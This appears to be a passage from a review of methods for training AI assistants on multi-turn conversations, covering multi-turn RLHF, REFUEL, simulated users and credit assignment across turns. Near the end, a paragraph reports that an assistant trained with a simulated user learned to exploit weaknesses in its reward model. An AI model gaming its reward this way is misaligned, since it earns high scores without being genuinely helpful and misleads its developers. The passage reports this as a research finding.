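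Accuracy was modestly lower for longer conversations. In the larger training split, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 57.6% for conversations with at least four user messages to 53.3% for those with at least seven, while the best reward model's accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.1%.

Ramnath and colleagues raised GPT-4o's test score to 64.1% with a series of prompts. The first asked it to label each message's purpose, such as asking, thanking or giving feedback. If its two answers still disagreed, another prompt asked it to check the replies against principles such as relevance and clarity. A final prompt broke nearly half of the remaining ties.

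The labels probably limit these scores as much as the judges do. GPT-4o scored about 75% on two other datasets of similarly long conversations, and Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs with equivalent or equally plausible replies. On a different sample, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Even a judge that predicted every pick would only identify which reply looked better.

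### Training an assistant on complete conversations

The most direct test of whether the missing branches matter is to train assistants with and without them. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, did this with a simulated lesson. One small language model played a teacher and another a student, while Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

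- **Forecast.** The judge sees two replies by the teacher and chooses between them by their likely effect on the whole conversation.
- **Continuation.** The models finish the lesson from both replies. The judge compares the two lessons, and the reply that began the better one gets the "chosen" label.
- **Whole conversation.** The judge compares two complete lessons that share only their starting point, and training takes account of how each reply contributed to the result.

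With ordinary reward models, the teacher trained on whole conversations won 60% of comparisons against the forecast teacher and 59% against the continuation teacher. The continuation teacher won only 49% against the forecast teacher, so simulating the missing branch did not help in this experiment when training still treated each turn as a separate problem. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels based on continuations go out of date as the teacher changes during training. They also point out that labels on sibling replies compare only choices along the same path.

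Their best method learned to predict which of two conversations the judge would prefer, without scoring either one, and trained the teacher against versions of itself. The aim was a Nash equilibrium, here a way of teaching that no alternative beats more than half the time. Unlike a single score, this can handle preferences that form a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The resulting teacher won 65% of comparisons against the forecast teacher.

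Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) addressed outdated labels in *Regressing the Relative Future* by generating new branches with the current assistant. Their method, REFUEL, has the assistant talk to a simulated user, then returns to a random turn, generates a second reply to the same history and continues from there to the end. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies, for that simulated user and that reward model.

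Training then adjusts the assistant so that

ln(new odds of A over B / old odds of A over B) ≈ η × (final score through A − final score through B)

The number η controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose the conversation through draft A scores 5, the one through question B scores 7, and η is 0.1. The odds of choosing draft A over question B should then be multiplied by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the two replies were equally likely before, the assistant would choose draft A 45% of the time when it gives one of the two.

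Any fixed amount that the reward model adds for the shared history cancels out in this difference. But the two conversations have different histories by their last turn, so the method works only if final scores are comparable across histories. Training a reward model only on sibling replies, which share a history, doesn't ensure this. Training on pairs like those in *MUSIC* might help.

The experiments separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of practicing on the assistant's own histories instead of those in a dataset. All four versions below use the same basic learning rule. The percentages show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant to the model it started from:

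| Histories used in training | What training compares | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last replies | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| From the dataset | Continuations to the end | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The assistant's own | Last replies | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The assistant's own | Continuations to the end (REFUEL) | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

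Each change adds about 3 points to the average, and the two together add about 5. The version that used neither was the best at the first turn and the worst at the last, as we would expect if training on other assistants' histories prepares a model poorly for its own. Each figure for a single turn comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one gap.

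Gao and colleagues also used HH-RLHF conversations, with the workers' messages fixed in advance. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the starting model, while the other three versions won 78.6% to 80.2%. This test can reward consistency over several turns, but it can't measure the value of a clarifying question, because the fixed messages may not fit the new assistant's replies.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a particular goal, so it can answer such questions. The researchers can turn their scores for simulated continuations into preference pairs. These have the same format as pairs in HH-RLHF, but the "chosen" reply is the one whose simulated continuations scored higher.

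To test whether the continuations themselves made the difference, researchers trained assistants to help write documents. For one version, they scored the immediate reply on task success, length and interactivity. For the others, they applied the same measures after one, two or three simulated turns. The assistants trained with simulated turns produced better documents in shorter conversations, and adding more turns generally helped further.

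Across tasks, most of the improvement was in an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. On documents, that rating rose from 0.62 for an ordinary model told to ask questions to 0.92 for the best trained version. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. Training and these evaluations used the same simulated user, so the researchers' study with 201 people is better evidence that real users benefit.

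### Newer methods and their simulated users

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, so the sizes of their gains are mainly of historical interest. In 2026, researchers have worked more on identifying which turns deserve credit for a good conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a single final reward gives the same credit to a useful question, a mistake and the later repair. If all the simulated attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the usual method of comparing them.

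Comparing replies to the same history at every turn would solve this, but it requires a full tree of branches, which *MICA* (2026) describes as impractical. Its method, designed for emotional support, instead combines the immediate reply's reward with later rewards. *EIBench* (2026) gets its turn-by-turn evidence from a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after each reply.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* keeps a final check on task success and adds credit based on the simulated user's next message. In the letter example, the user's correction would immediately count against draft A, even if the final letter was good. HH-RLHF contains real reactions of this kind, but only to replies that workers picked.

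Another way to save effort is to branch conversations only at important points. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reuses openings such as greetings and identity checks, and has a language model select where new branches start. The method is for testing assistants, not training them. The branches still come from a simulated user, and which divergences count as important now also depends on a model's judgment.

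Some new multi-turn preference data contains no evidence about branches. *TurnWise* (2026) pairs a reply from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and marks the strong model's reply as preferred. These labels are easy to produce and usually sensible, but they don't depend on what either reply would have led to.

Longer simulations also don't fix a faulty reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant trained on complete conversations with a simulated user, and its reward was the average score of its replies. It learned to exploit the same weaknesses in the reward model as when it trained on single replies. Averaging the scores also includes the undetermined history offsets.

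Simulated users are improving as well. *TRACER* (2026) describes one that first learns from real dialogues and is then trained in whole conversations with an assistant, each of which runs until the user accepts an offer, gives up or reaches a limit. Training rewards it for staying close to what a real person did in the matching dialogue, including when that person lost patience, which is a stricter standard than sounding plausible. However, if the simulated conversation diverges from the real one, the real person's messages may no longer be the right ones to imitate.
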